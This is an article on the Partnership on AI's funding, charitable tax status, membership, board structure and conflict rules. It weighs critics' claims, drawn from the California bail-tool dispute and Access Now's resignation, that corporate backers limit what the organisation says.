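# The Partnership on AI: funding, board structure and nonprofit governance

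## What the Partnership on AI is and who belongs to it

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (PAI) is a San Francisco charity that brings companies, universities, media organisations and advocacy groups together to work out how to develop and use artificial intelligence responsibly. Large technology companies founded it in 2016. In 2024 it had 28 employees and an income of about $9 million, and by the end of 2025 it had about 140 member organisations, which it calls Partners. According to PAI, companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025. Its rules also give them half the seats on its board. Much of the argument about PAI is over whether it can say things that its corporate backers would dislike.

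PAI's work consists of meetings, research and guidance. PAI says Partners can join research projects, attend international forums, help write industry guidelines and help educate policymakers. Its guidance is voluntary and covers topics such as releasing foundation models (the large general-purpose systems that underlie chatbots) and labelling AI-generated images and video. PAI is not a regulator, and its published terms do not require Partners to follow its recommendations.

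PAI has limited power over companies. Organisations chose whether to support its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices for AI-generated media that PAI launched in 2023. Supporters were obliged only to write a case study of how they had applied it, and Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* counts 16 of these, from Adobe, OpenAI, the BBC, Meta and others. PAI cannot compel organisations to take part in its newer scheme either. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a page for its tenth anniversary in 2026, announces a public "Global AI Progress Hub" where organisations may post what they are doing, along with a yearly report on whether those actions have had results.

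### The founding

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its AI laboratory DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. In their joint press release, which appears in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised a non-profit organisation that would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. They also promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. Fortune (2016) reported that the group did not intend to lobby governments. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning and its representative on the new board, told the press that the partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society".

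Most of the people who represented the Partnership at its launch were scientists. Google DeepMind's announcement (2016) pictured four founders: Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Horvitz and Suleyman became interim co-chairs, and Apple joined in January 2017 with founding-member status, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

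PAI has since described its origins in two ways. On its *Transparency and Governance* page, which sets out its rules, it describes its founders as a coalition of people from technology companies, civil society and universities. Its anniversary page names five technology companies and nobody else. The 2016 press release fits the second version better, since the companies made the announcement and had yet to invite the others. But the first version has some basis, because six Directors from the non-profit side joined the company representatives when the board first formed. There is no dispute that Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft all funded PAI through multi-year grants. PAI took in about $7.5 million in contributions in 2017, its first year as a legal entity.

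### A charity rather than a trade association

Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts 27 kinds of organisation from income tax, and the founders could choose between two that suited a group of companies with a shared interest in AI.

PAI is a 501(c)(3), a category that includes charitable, educational and scientific organisations, among others. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return PAI must serve a public purpose. It may not distribute its earnings to insiders or operate chiefly to benefit private parties, and it must report on its yearly tax return whether it has entered into an "excess benefit transaction", such as overpaying a director, with someone who has influence over it. It also may not campaign for or against candidates for office.

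It may lobby, within limits. The official form text in Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023) sets out two regimes. A charity can elect to have its lobbying measured by a formula. In that case it may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to public opinion. For a charity that spends what PAI spent in 2024, about $8.4 million, the sum is

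$225,000 + 5% × ($8.4 million − $1.5 million) ≈ $570,000 a year.

A charity that does not make the election has no such figure to follow. It must describe its lobbying in detail and state whether the activity has caused it to lose its 501(c)(3) status. In 2020 PAI entered only zeros on the page where electing charities list their lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so it excludes much policy work, such as publishing research that officials happen to read. PAI has taken on some of this policy work since 2016. According to its own timeline, it entered "the policy sphere" in 2023 and helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025.

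The alternative was a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. These organizations may advance their members' common business interests and lobby for them without the limit that applies to charities. Member companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying. For this reason, a trade association must state on its tax return whether it has notified members of that share.

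The founders gave up the right to use PAI as an industry lobby when they chose the charitable form, but they gave up little else. Charitable status depends on what an organization is for and who benefits from it. Companies may found a charity, fund it and sit on its board, and they may benefit from it if the benefits are incidental to its public purpose. Better customer trust might well be one such benefit. A 501(c)(3) could also consistently avoid subjects awkward for its donors without breaking any tax rule.

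Most tax-exempt organisations must disclose their finances and governance each year in a return called Form 990, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. (ProPublica is a news organisation that keeps a public database of these filings.) Organisations with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version, and very small ones need only file an electronic postcard. The full form lists income by type, spending, assets, directors' names, senior staff pay and policies such as those on conflicts of interest. Anyone may ask to see it, and PAI posts its returns from 2019 onwards on its website.

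The public copy of the form need not name donors. The schedule of large contributions in PAI's 2020 return lists $400,000 each from donors 13 and 14 but leaves their names and addresses blank. Readers therefore cannot tell from the return whether a given gift came from Microsoft or from a charitable foundation.

### How an organisation becomes a Partner

Organisations can apply to join PAI at any time of year, and the board must approve every application. For-profit Partners make a charitable contribution each year, while non-profit Partners pay nothing.

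PAI's description of these steps does not give the amount of the contribution or say whether it varies with a member's size or revenue. An outsider cannot tell whether a start-up that tests AI systems pays far less than Amazon or about the same. That makes it hard to say how much PAI would lose if any one company left. The procedure also gives the board, and therefore the companies that hold half its seats, a say in who else joins.

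PAI speaks of "membership", but its Partners do not seem to be members in the legal sense, meaning people or bodies with a vote over who runs the organisation, though the evidence is indirect. On Form 990, a filer must state whether it has members or stockholders, whether they or anyone else can elect or appoint directors, and whether any governance decision needs approval from outside the board. It must explain any yes answer on Schedule O. In Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, Schedule O contains explanations for five other lines in the same part of the form, including those on the use of an outside firm to manage PAI's finances and on how the board sets the chief executive's pay, but none for these three questions. PAI therefore probably answered no to all three, which would mean that the board chooses its own successors.

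This is inferred from a missing explanation, and a filer that ticked yes and forgot to explain would leave the same gap. There is also some evidence against it, at least for the founding companies. The Partnership on AI (PAI) writes that Google and DeepMind "share a Board seat that rotates year over year", which looks rather like a seat those two related companies are entitled to fill, whatever the formal position. PAI describes no such arrangement for ordinary Partners, who can advise, attend and contribute but apparently cannot vote board members in or out.

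### Growth

The first large group of new members joined in 2017. Axios reported that it included companies and several advocacy groups, among them the Future of Privacy Forum, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Upturn, a Washington consultancy that works on data and civil rights, also joined. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was already involved. By 2019 PAI had more than 100 Partners. An older, undated version of its website, apparently from about that time or a little later, lists "100+" Partners in 13 countries, over half of them non-profits.

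After that the pace slackened. PAI counted 128 Partners in 16 countries at the end of 2024, 17 of them new that year. In March 2025, as the Partnership on AI announced, it added the payments company Mastercard, the research programme Responsible AI UK and a business group called Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose. Ten more followed in October, and the Partnership on AI then put the total at more than 140 organisations in 17 countries. The October group was a mixed one:

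- companies: Invisible Technologies, which supplies training services to AI developers, and Resaro, which tests AI systems
- a government body: the Korea AI Safety Institute
- a research centre: Mila, in Montreal
- others, mostly non-profits: Concordia AI, EqualAI, Humane Intelligence, Impact AI, SeedAI and the child-protection group Thorn

The Partnership on AI's own most recent total, from December 2025, was 140 Partners, 25 of them based in the European Union or the United Kingdom. In April 2026 the Partnership added five more: the law firm DLA Piper, the Spanish research foundation ELLIS Alicante, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI. It classes four of the five as non-profits. It gave no new total, but there are now about 145 Partners if none have left.

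Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 141 Partners. Fewer than 30 of them, roughly a fifth, are commercial companies, but companies hold half the board seats. Some of the other Partners also have ties to industry. Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and Software.org is the foundation of BSA, a trade association for software companies. Several more, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, are grant-makers, whose position is very different from that of a small advocacy group with no money to give.

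### Who has left, and who is missing

The Partnership's 2025 membership list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not Anthropic, a leading AI developer, or the chip-maker Nvidia. Baidu, which in 2018 became the first Chinese company to join, is no longer on the list.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020, but none of these advocacy groups appears in the 2024 or 2025 member lists. The 2024 list is incomplete. It has only 118 names against a stated total of 128, and it omits the Omidyar Network and the Annie E. Casey Foundation, which both joined that year. The 2025 list matches PAI's stated total almost exactly, so the three groups have very probably left.

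It is harder to establish when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still appears on the Partnership on AI's older web page, which lists "100+" Partners. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch do not, but Google and Facebook are missing too, so the page can't be used to date the two groups' departure. PAI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 record arrivals but no departures. Access Now, a digital-rights group that resigned in October 2020, published its reasons, but the other three may have left for different ones.

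Organisations drop off such lists for many reasons. McKinsey, Samsung and *The New York Times* were on the older page but are not on the 2025 list. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was also on the older page, and it closed in 2024. The ACLU, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology and WITNESS, which trains people to document abuses on video, were still Partners in 2025, so rights groups have not left PAI as a bloc.

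## The case that PAI's rules keep it independent

PAI bases its claim to independence on rules that limit what companies can do with their money and board seats. The founders accepted stricter limits than tax law required. Companies may not hold a majority of the board, directors do not decide what PAI's projects conclude, and the companies' main contributions come without instructions on how to spend them. A company therefore has no formal way to order PAI to drop an awkward recommendation.

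The Partnership on AI says it aims for Partners to "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". This promise offers good protection against a company that wants something its competitors do not, but less against several companies that want the same thing.

### Equal halves of the board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of Directors from not-for-profit organisations and for-profit companies. The first board had twelve Directors. The six founding companies, counting Apple, held one seat each, with Google sharing its seat with DeepMind. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists the other six: Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit; Carol Rose of the ACLU; Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; the economist Jason Furman; Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley; and Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State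 University.

Google and DeepMind share one seat, which stops Google's corporate group from casting two votes. The seat is supposed to rotate every year, but the filings ProPublica has collected for 2017 to 2024 list someone from DeepMind on the board in every year except 2021, when Greg Corrado of Google appears instead. Partnership on AI's undated *Meet the Team* roster lists both Corrado and DeepMind's Thore Graepel, and may date from a handover.

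By 2024 the board had grown to 18 people from outside PAI's staff. The latest full roster, PAI's *Our Team*, predates three replacements that PAI announced in August 2025. With those replacements included, the Directors divide by employer as follows.

| Companies | Other organisations |
|---|---|
| Amazon: Rohit Prasad | ACLU: Esha Bhandari |
| Apple: Jerremy Holland | AI Collaborative: Martin Tisné |
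| Capital One: Prem Natarajan | BBC: Jatin Aythora |
| Google DeepMind: Helen King | Brookings Institution: Nicol Turner Lee |
| IBM: Roslyn Docktor | Brown University: Suresh Venkatasubramanian |
| Intel: Lama Nachman | Ford Foundation: Lori McGlinchey |
| Meta: Joelle Pineau | University of Pretoria: Vukosi Marivate |
| Microsoft: Natasha Crampton | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation: Angela Kane |
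| OpenAI: Brittany Smith | The Why Not Lab: Christina Colclough |

The board is evenly split, with nine seats on each side, if the BBC counts as a not-for-profit organisation, but companies have ten seats to eight if it counts as a company. PAI's governance page does not explain how it classes the BBC, but the roster fits the bylaw only if the BBC is a non-profit. That is a reasonable way to class a public broadcaster with no shareholders, even one with commercial subsidiaries. The Why Not Lab's status is also uncertain, because PAI does not give its legal form. Colclough founded it to advise on digital technology, but she is an advocate for workers' rights, and counting her as an industry representative would defeat the purpose of the rule. OpenAI, which was on the non-profit side in 2017, now holds one of the nine company seats.

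The roster may have changed again. Holland's term ended in 2026, and PAI has not said in its announcement whether he keeps a vote or who will represent Apple. Docktor's place on the roster is also slightly uncertain, because PAI names only King and Colclough as new Directors in its annual report for 2025.

PAI's board has not always been split equally between company Directors and others. The filing for 2018 lists six company Directors and three others, excluding a secretary and a treasurer who seem to have been officers only. The filing for 2023 lists eight and seven. These lists include anyone who served during the year, so they don't reliably show the balance on a given day, and vacancies may explain the gaps. PAI corrected the balance in 2024, when it announced six new Directors, four from outside industry and two from companies.

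Parity denies companies a majority. On a board of 18, a proposal would need ten votes, so the nine company Directors could not pass one alone, though they could defeat one by voting together. The other nine would have the same power to block, and the best argument for the rule is that companies therefore cannot set PAI's strategy without persuading somebody from outside industry.

PAI reports 19 voting Directors in its *Form 990* for 2024 but names only 18 from outside its staff. The nineteenth is almost certainly Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, whom the older roster lists as a Director. Nineteen seats cannot be divided equally, so either Finlay is left out of the parity count or the non-profit side has one extra vote. Either way, she would break a nine-to-nine tie. Companies voting as a bloc could then stop a proposal only if she sided with them or abstained, or if someone on the other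 side was absent. The board also approves her pay, so the person with the deciding vote needs the confidence of both halves.

The founding companies held half the seats in 2017 and now hold a third of the seats that go to outsiders. Companies on the board would not necessarily vote together. Capital One is a bank that uses AI, Intel makes chips, and Meta and OpenAI compete with each other. If a proposal criticised one company's product, the others might let it pass. They have more reason to unite against recommendations that would cost all of them money, such as compulsory audits, and their blocking power matters most in those votes.

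### Who leads the board

The parity rule does not cover the chair. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board from the first filing, for 2017, until October 2023. The 2023 filing still lists him, but the Partnership on AI (2023) announced on 4 October that Holland, Apple's director of AI research, had succeeded him. Company employees chaired PAI continuously until 2026, when PAI appointed Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development.

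The vice-chairs have been more mixed. Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was vice-chair under Horvitz, and Pineau of Meta and Aythora followed in 2023. Natarajan of Capital One and Turner Lee, a researcher on technology and inequality, took over in 2026. People from companies have also led some committees. The roster from before August 2025 lists Francesca Rossi of IBM as chair of the audit committee and Smith of OpenAI as chair of the development committee, which in a charity usually deals with fundraising. The treasurer and secretary at that time came from outside industry.

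PAI's governance page gives the chair no special powers. A chair ordinarily has a large say in what a board discusses, but nothing in the filings shows that Horvitz or Holland used the position to benefit an employer. The long run of chairs from companies is better evidence of who had standing in PAI than of influence over any particular decision.

Companies have also changed the sort of person they send to the board. Microsoft replaced Horvitz, a scientist, with Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. IBM replaced Rossi, an AI researcher and one of the founding Directors, with Docktor, who runs the company's public policy work across AI, privacy and other fields. Crampton and King of Google DeepMind work on the same problems as PAI, and may be more useful to it than a laboratory scientist would be. But a head of public policy is employed to advance the company's position with governments,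 so it is harder for that person to treat a board seat as a personal role.

Some seats on the other side of the board have also gone to people whose employers fund PAI. An earlier version of PAI's governance page lists the MacArthur and Ford foundations among its six funders at the time, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* describes PAI as a grantee. Sears worked for MacArthur while he was vice-chair, and McGlinchey of Ford joined the board in 2024. All nine companies in the table are Partners, so they contribute too. If Ford still gives, at least ten of the 18 outside Directors work for PAI's donors.

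This does not make the foundations allies of the companies. They do not sell AI systems, and their grants make PAI less reliant on companies that do. A foundation official can probably annoy Microsoft at less risk than the head of a small charity. Still, an official of a large funder is an odd representative of the people AI affects, and giving such officials seats does little to rebut the charge that ordinary non-profits have no power in PAI.

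### Limits on Directors and donors

Directors approve PAI's overall research plan and strategy but do not decide the substance or results of individual projects. PAI says this is because its work should be free to depart from "the profit interests of founding companies".

Suppose PAI's staff concluded that social media platforms should label every AI-generated video. Under this rule, Meta's Director could not ask the board to remove the recommendation, but could vote on the strategy that determined whether PAI worked on video in the first place. Influence over strategy is much harder to detect than suppression of a finding, which leaves behind a draft and authors who remember it. There is usually no such evidence when a subject never enters the strategy.

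The rule applies to Directors, not Partners, so staff from member companies can join projects and argue over the wording alongside staff from universities and advocacy groups. PAI's page setting out the rule gives no example of a recommendation that went ahead against a founder's wishes. Form 990 has no question on the matter, so the filings neither support nor undermine the claim.

PAI has a similar rule for money. It treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support, meaning the company gives to PAI as a whole and receives no goods or services in return. Amazon could not use such a contribution to buy a report on warehouse robots or to block one. PAI's managers can spend the money on work that the donor did not ask for and may not like. Many charities have less of this freedom because they depend on grants for specified projects.

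But a donor can influence PAI without earmarking its gift or attaching conditions to it. Companies contribute yearly, so each can decline to give the next year. Even if no company threatens to do so, PAI's managers know how much of its revenue comes from companies and can work out which projects might put a renewal at risk. A company can also raise objections earlier, through a Director, when the board approves the strategy.

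This pressure has limits. A company that left PAI soon after a critical report would invite questions about why, and it would lose its place in discussions that its competitors still attended. PAI might also be able to bear the loss of one contributor among many. How much it has to fear depends on its finances rather than its rules, specifically the size of its largest gifts and of its reserves.

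### Conflicts of interest

According to the 2024 return, PAI's written conflict-of-interest policy covers Directors, officers, key employees and members of committees to which the board has delegated powers. Anyone with an actual or possible conflict must disclose the financial interest and all the important facts to the board or committee considering the "transaction or arrangement".

The conflict-of-interest policy is about transactions. If PAI wanted to rent an office from a Director or hire a Director's consulting firm, the policy would ensure that the interest was disclosed. It would be much less useful if the board were discussing whether to study the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. A Director from one of those companies would have an obvious stake in the decision, but PAI would not be entering into a transaction with the Director. Disclosure would also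 add little, because the rest of the board would already know where the Director worked.

The form also asks charities that monitor and enforce their policy to describe how they do it. The Partnership on AI explains in its answer who must disclose what, and to whom, but does not describe any checks or say whether a conflicted Director must leave the room or refrain from voting. The full policy may well cover both.

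PAI reports that 17 of its 19 voting Directors in 2024 were "independent", which on Form 990 refers to a person's financial dealings with the charity. Broadly, a Director is independent if the charity does not employ them, has not paid them more than $10,000 that year as a contractor, and has no reportable transaction with them or their family. A Director who gives money to the charity, in any amount, or works for a donor can still count as independent.

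Nine of the 19 Directors worked for companies, and PAI classed all but two of the 19 as independent. Finlay, as an employee, must have been one of the two, so PAI correctly classed at least eight of the nine company Directors as independent of PAI. This is good evidence that Directors were not making a living from the charity. ProPublica shows a payment of $5,900 to Bhandari of the ACLU and nothing to the other 17 outside Directors. PAI's classification does not show that they were independent of the AI industry.

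The bylaws would settle several of these points, including how PAI classes the BBC, whether the chief executive counts towards parity, and what happens when a seat falls vacant. PAI summarises the parity rule on its governance page but does not link to the text. It states in its 2024 return that its governing documents are available to the public "upon reasonable request". That is a fair level of openness for a charity of its size, but since PAI relies on a bylaw to prove its independence, it would lose little by posting the bylaw on the same page.

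### The SAIGE Council and Microsoft's gift

PAI's newest safeguard is a panel of experts called the SAIGE Council, which it launched on 29 October 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Announcements*. Finlay described the council as "fundamental" to her commitment to high-quality, independent guidance. PAI named 13 initial members. Seven were from universities, among them the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and the philosopher David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. Three worked for companies: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of OpenAI, Abigail Sellen of Microsoft, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Quiñonero Candela had earlier been Facebook's Director on PAI's board, and PAI now lists him as "Ex-OpenAI".

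Companies therefore held less than a quarter of the council's seats, compared with half of the board's. Academics with secure jobs and their own reputations are also well placed to tell PAI that a plan is timid or a piece of research is weak, and companies would find it hard to dismiss them if they said so in public.

The council has little power, however. Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* gives it the task of advising on the new strategic plan, identifying research needs, recommending actions and eventually producing a public "roadmap". PAI describes no power to veto a decision, examine a complaint about corporate pressure or publish a dissent. Finlay chairs the council. It cannot protect PAI from its own board, though it can improve PAI's judgement if she and the board want to listen.

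Microsoft paid to get the council started. At its annual forum in December 2024, the Partnership on AI (2024) announced a "SAIGE Fund", which Microsoft had established with a gift in honour of Horvitz. The fund was to help form an international body of experts who would inform PAI's choice of priorities. Crampton, a Microsoft executive and PAI Director, said the gift would support "the forthcoming SAIGE advisory body". This body almost certainly became the council, since the two share a name and purpose. PAI did not give the size of the gift, and when it launched the council ten months later it did not mention Microsoft's money. Other donors may have contributed since.

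None of this shows that Microsoft chose the council's members or expects anything from them, and a gift to set up a council is less worrying than a gift to pay for a particular conclusion. But the council advises on PAI's priorities, which are where PAI's other rules leave companies some influence. PAI would have made a stronger case for the council's independence if it had named the funder at the launch.

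The gift also appears to conflict with the rule on corporate money, because money for a named fund with a stated purpose is earmarked in the ordinary sense of the word. PAI's accounts do not show clearly how it treated the gift. At the start of 2024 it held $1,005,000 in net assets that donors had restricted to a purpose or a period. At the end of the year, four weeks after Microsoft's announcement, it reported none. The money may have arrived in 2025, or PAI may have recorded it as general support despite the fund's name.

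Alternatively, the gift may fall outside the rule, which covers only "primary" corporate funding. PAI does not define the word on its governance page. If it means the yearly contribution that every for-profit Partner makes, Microsoft's additional gift did not break the rule. But under that definition, any company could pay for an activity of its choice as long as it also made its ordinary contribution.

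## The case that company influence limits what PAI says

PAI's rules stop any one company from giving it orders, but its critics argue that companies can limit what it says without giving any. PAI looks for positions that companies and their opponents can both accept, and companies will rarely accept a proposal that would cost them a lot of money. PAI's staff can foresee this, so they may drop such proposals before anyone objects.

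A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban it. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies tend to support the first two and oppose bans. Even sound advice on using a technology responsibly suits these companies, because it is based on the assumption that the technology will stay in use.

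The critics also see PAI's mixed membership as part of the problem. Most of its Partners are non-profits and universities, whose names make its advice more credible. If they cannot change the advice much, the companies gain credibility while giving the non-profits little in return. Leaving may not help, since the companies would face one fewer opponent in the next discussion.

### The California bail dispute

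In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial, with risk assessment tools. These statistical models use facts such as a defendant's age and criminal history to predict how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The law also required the Judicial Council of California to address bias in the tools. According to the Partnership on AI, the bail bond industry funded a ballot measure to repeal the law. Voters rejected the law in November 2020, so it never took effect.

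In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council on "minimum requirements for responsible deployment" of risk assessment tools, such as unbiased data, user training, transparency and checks after the tools came into use. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab, which was a PAI Partner, objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether. The tools learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which reflect police decisions as well as people's behaviour, and the researchers did not believe that technical adjustments could make the results fair. They feared that a list of requirements would make the tools look fixable. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment, and another called it "weak".

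In the final version, PAI added that "many experts" thought courts could never justly detain people on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing, but it did not adopt this view as its own. Ochigame dismissed the addition as a "meek concession".

Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, shared some of the frustration. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had suggested to Ito that search and social media companies should regulate themselves. Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups, and that in PAI "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as bail risk scores. He was writing privately to someone he regarded as a potential funder, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. Ochigame also describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of "AI ethics"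 had turned into "whitewashing". Neither man answered The Intercept's requests for comment. Ochigame and the others urged Ito to leave PAI, but the Media Lab stayed.

### How far PAI opposed the tools

In April 2019, PAI published a full study, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which is much tougher than Ochigame's account of the earlier statement would suggest. PAI set out ten requirements and wrote that it did not believe any existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them.

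The hardest requirement is that the data measure crime rather than arrests. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available records mostly show whether the police arrested someone. The difference hardly matters for bank robbery, because banks report nearly every robbery, but it matters a great deal for marijuana possession, because police arrest Black Americans far more often than white Americans although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. Developers would have to correct the records with other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, and show that the correction had worked. PAI knew of no tool whose makers had done this.

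Even so, PAI did not call for a ban. It wrote that courts should not detain anyone based on the tools alone, but that it might be reasonable to use them to release more people automatically. It said governments could either stop using the tools in detention decisions until their makers had shown that the problems were gone, or try to improve them, and it did not choose between these options. VentureBeat (2020) later wrote that PAI had "opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessments", which makes PAI's position sound firmer than it was. PAI's own press release had a milder title, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019).

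However, PAI did answer part of the Media Lab group's objection, and it did not treat the whole problem as technical. It told legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms wherever they could, not just with cash bail or unaided judges. It cited Human Rights Watch's proposal that police should stop jailing most people accused of minor offences before trial. It also reported many members' fear that governments would adopt easy standards and carry on as before.

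Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, wrote on his homepage that it went no further because the experts agreed on what a tool would have to achieve, but not on whether it would ever be right to use one. The critics say this is how PAI works. A group that cannot agree on whether to use a technology can often still agree on conditions for using it, so it publishes the conditions.

But companies may not have caused the disagreement. When the report came out, VentureBeat described a split between members who thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data and members who thought an algorithm could do better than a biased judge. Academics with no ties to industry can hold either view. The Media Lab's own public record was also fairly mild. In a 2022 evaluation of a fund that supported the lab, Etulain, Barry and Horváth found that the lab had helped draft a letter urging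 the Massachusetts legislature to investigate the pros and cons of pretrial risk assessment more thoroughly.

Ochigame makes a good case that PAI's criticism of bail tools does not prove its independence. None of the major companies in PAI sold such tools, because the market was too small and too controversial, so PAI could criticise the tools without upsetting its funders. PAI told governments to reject any tool whose maker used trade secrecy to keep it closed to scrutiny, a demand that would have been riskier if Google or Microsoft had made one. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and leading supporter of the tools, did not seem very worried either. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), published four days after PAI's report, welcomed PAI's work and agreed with its principles. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, told VentureBeat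 that PAI had chosen criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake. That may well be true, but the choice still posed little risk to PAI's donors.

But the same reply weakens Ochigame's own case. If the companies had no stake in bail tools, their money does not easily explain why PAI's draft was mild. They might have worried that a government that bans one algorithm as irreparably unfair would go on to ban others, but none of the emails Ochigame quotes shows a company raising this worry or asking for changes to the draft. A simpler explanation is that PAI's staff wrote something most of their experts could support.

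### Facial recognition and Access Now

Facial recognition is a better test of company influence, because PAI's corporate members included two of its best-known vendors, Amazon and Microsoft. Several advocacy groups that were then Partners, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. In 2020 PAI published an educational guide to the technology for policymakers and the public, but it took no position on whether anyone should use it.

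Access Now, the digital-rights group, resigned that October after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it made two complaints that later writers have tended to treat as one. First, it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society regularly. Second, it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's publications could never match that position.

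The complaint about companies' conduct is serious, but it is about whether PAI achieves anything rather than what it says. PAI could publish bold advice and companies could still ignore it. Access Now may also have expected too much. When it joined, it wrote that it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but PAI has no power to enforce anything.

The complaint about a ban bears directly on what PAI can say, but Access Now attributed the problem to "radically differing views between stakeholders" and did not accuse any company of putting pressure on PAI. An organisation that included both Amazon and Access Now would probably have struggled to endorse a ban even if foundation grants had replaced company money, because the companies would still have been members.

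Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director at the time, answered that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. This was a fair point, since two years is not long to change how a company like Amazon behaves. She told VentureBeat that companies were already making "incremental choices" as a result of working with PAI. One of her examples was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises AI-altered video. This is weak evidence, because the contest was Facebook's own and PAI helped to govern it, as Claire Leibowicz describes in *Regulating Reality* (2025). Lyons also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues, but she would not name the companies, so nobody outside could check.

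Lyons said PAI had taken no stance on facial recognition because it decides case by case where it can have the most impact. This is a sensible way for a small charity to choose projects, but a worrying way to decide when to speak, because PAI will usually have the least impact where companies are most determined not to change. By then, some of PAI's own members had also gone further than PAI would recommend. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft, two of the main vendors of facial recognition, had announced temporary halts to sales of the technology to police.

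In the same interview, Lyons also acknowledged that PAI had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies and had formed no steering committee on the subject. The week before, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four had helped to launch PAI or joined it within months. PAI did have a project on sharing wealth and power more equally, and an organisation of its size has to leave most subjects alone, but omitting this one was awkward given its ties to the four companies.

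VentureBeat observed that PAI published its list of members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to each document. In its bail report, PAI credited 30 to 40 Partner organisations with suggestions or authorship and warned readers not to take the text as the view of any one of them. Xiang declined to name the contributors. Anonymity may let a company's researchers be franker than their employer would like, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a cautious sentence came from Microsoft, a university or PAI's own staff.

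### How much the evidence proves

Ochigame was not a neutral participant. Ochigame had volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition against the bail tools, and stopped working for Ito in August 2019 after Ito's first apology for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The emails are still real, and Ochigame quotes them directly, but readers see only the messages Ochigame selected and almost nothing from PAI's side.

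In the article's best-known line, an unnamed colleague wrote in a 2018 email, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." Taken literally, this is wrong, since non-profits are entitled to half the seats on PAI's board. But PAI's tax filing for that year lists more Directors from companies than from elsewhere, so the claim may have been close to the truth in practice.

Later writers have relied heavily on that email. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare technology companies' funding of academic work with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that funded a great deal of respectable science. Its leaders refused to fund proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous, and most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Abdalla and Abdalla present PAI as a similar institution. They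 write that its "non-Big Tech members" had realised that non-profits had no power in it, attributing one person's view to them as a group. Their other evidence about PAI is Access Now's letter.

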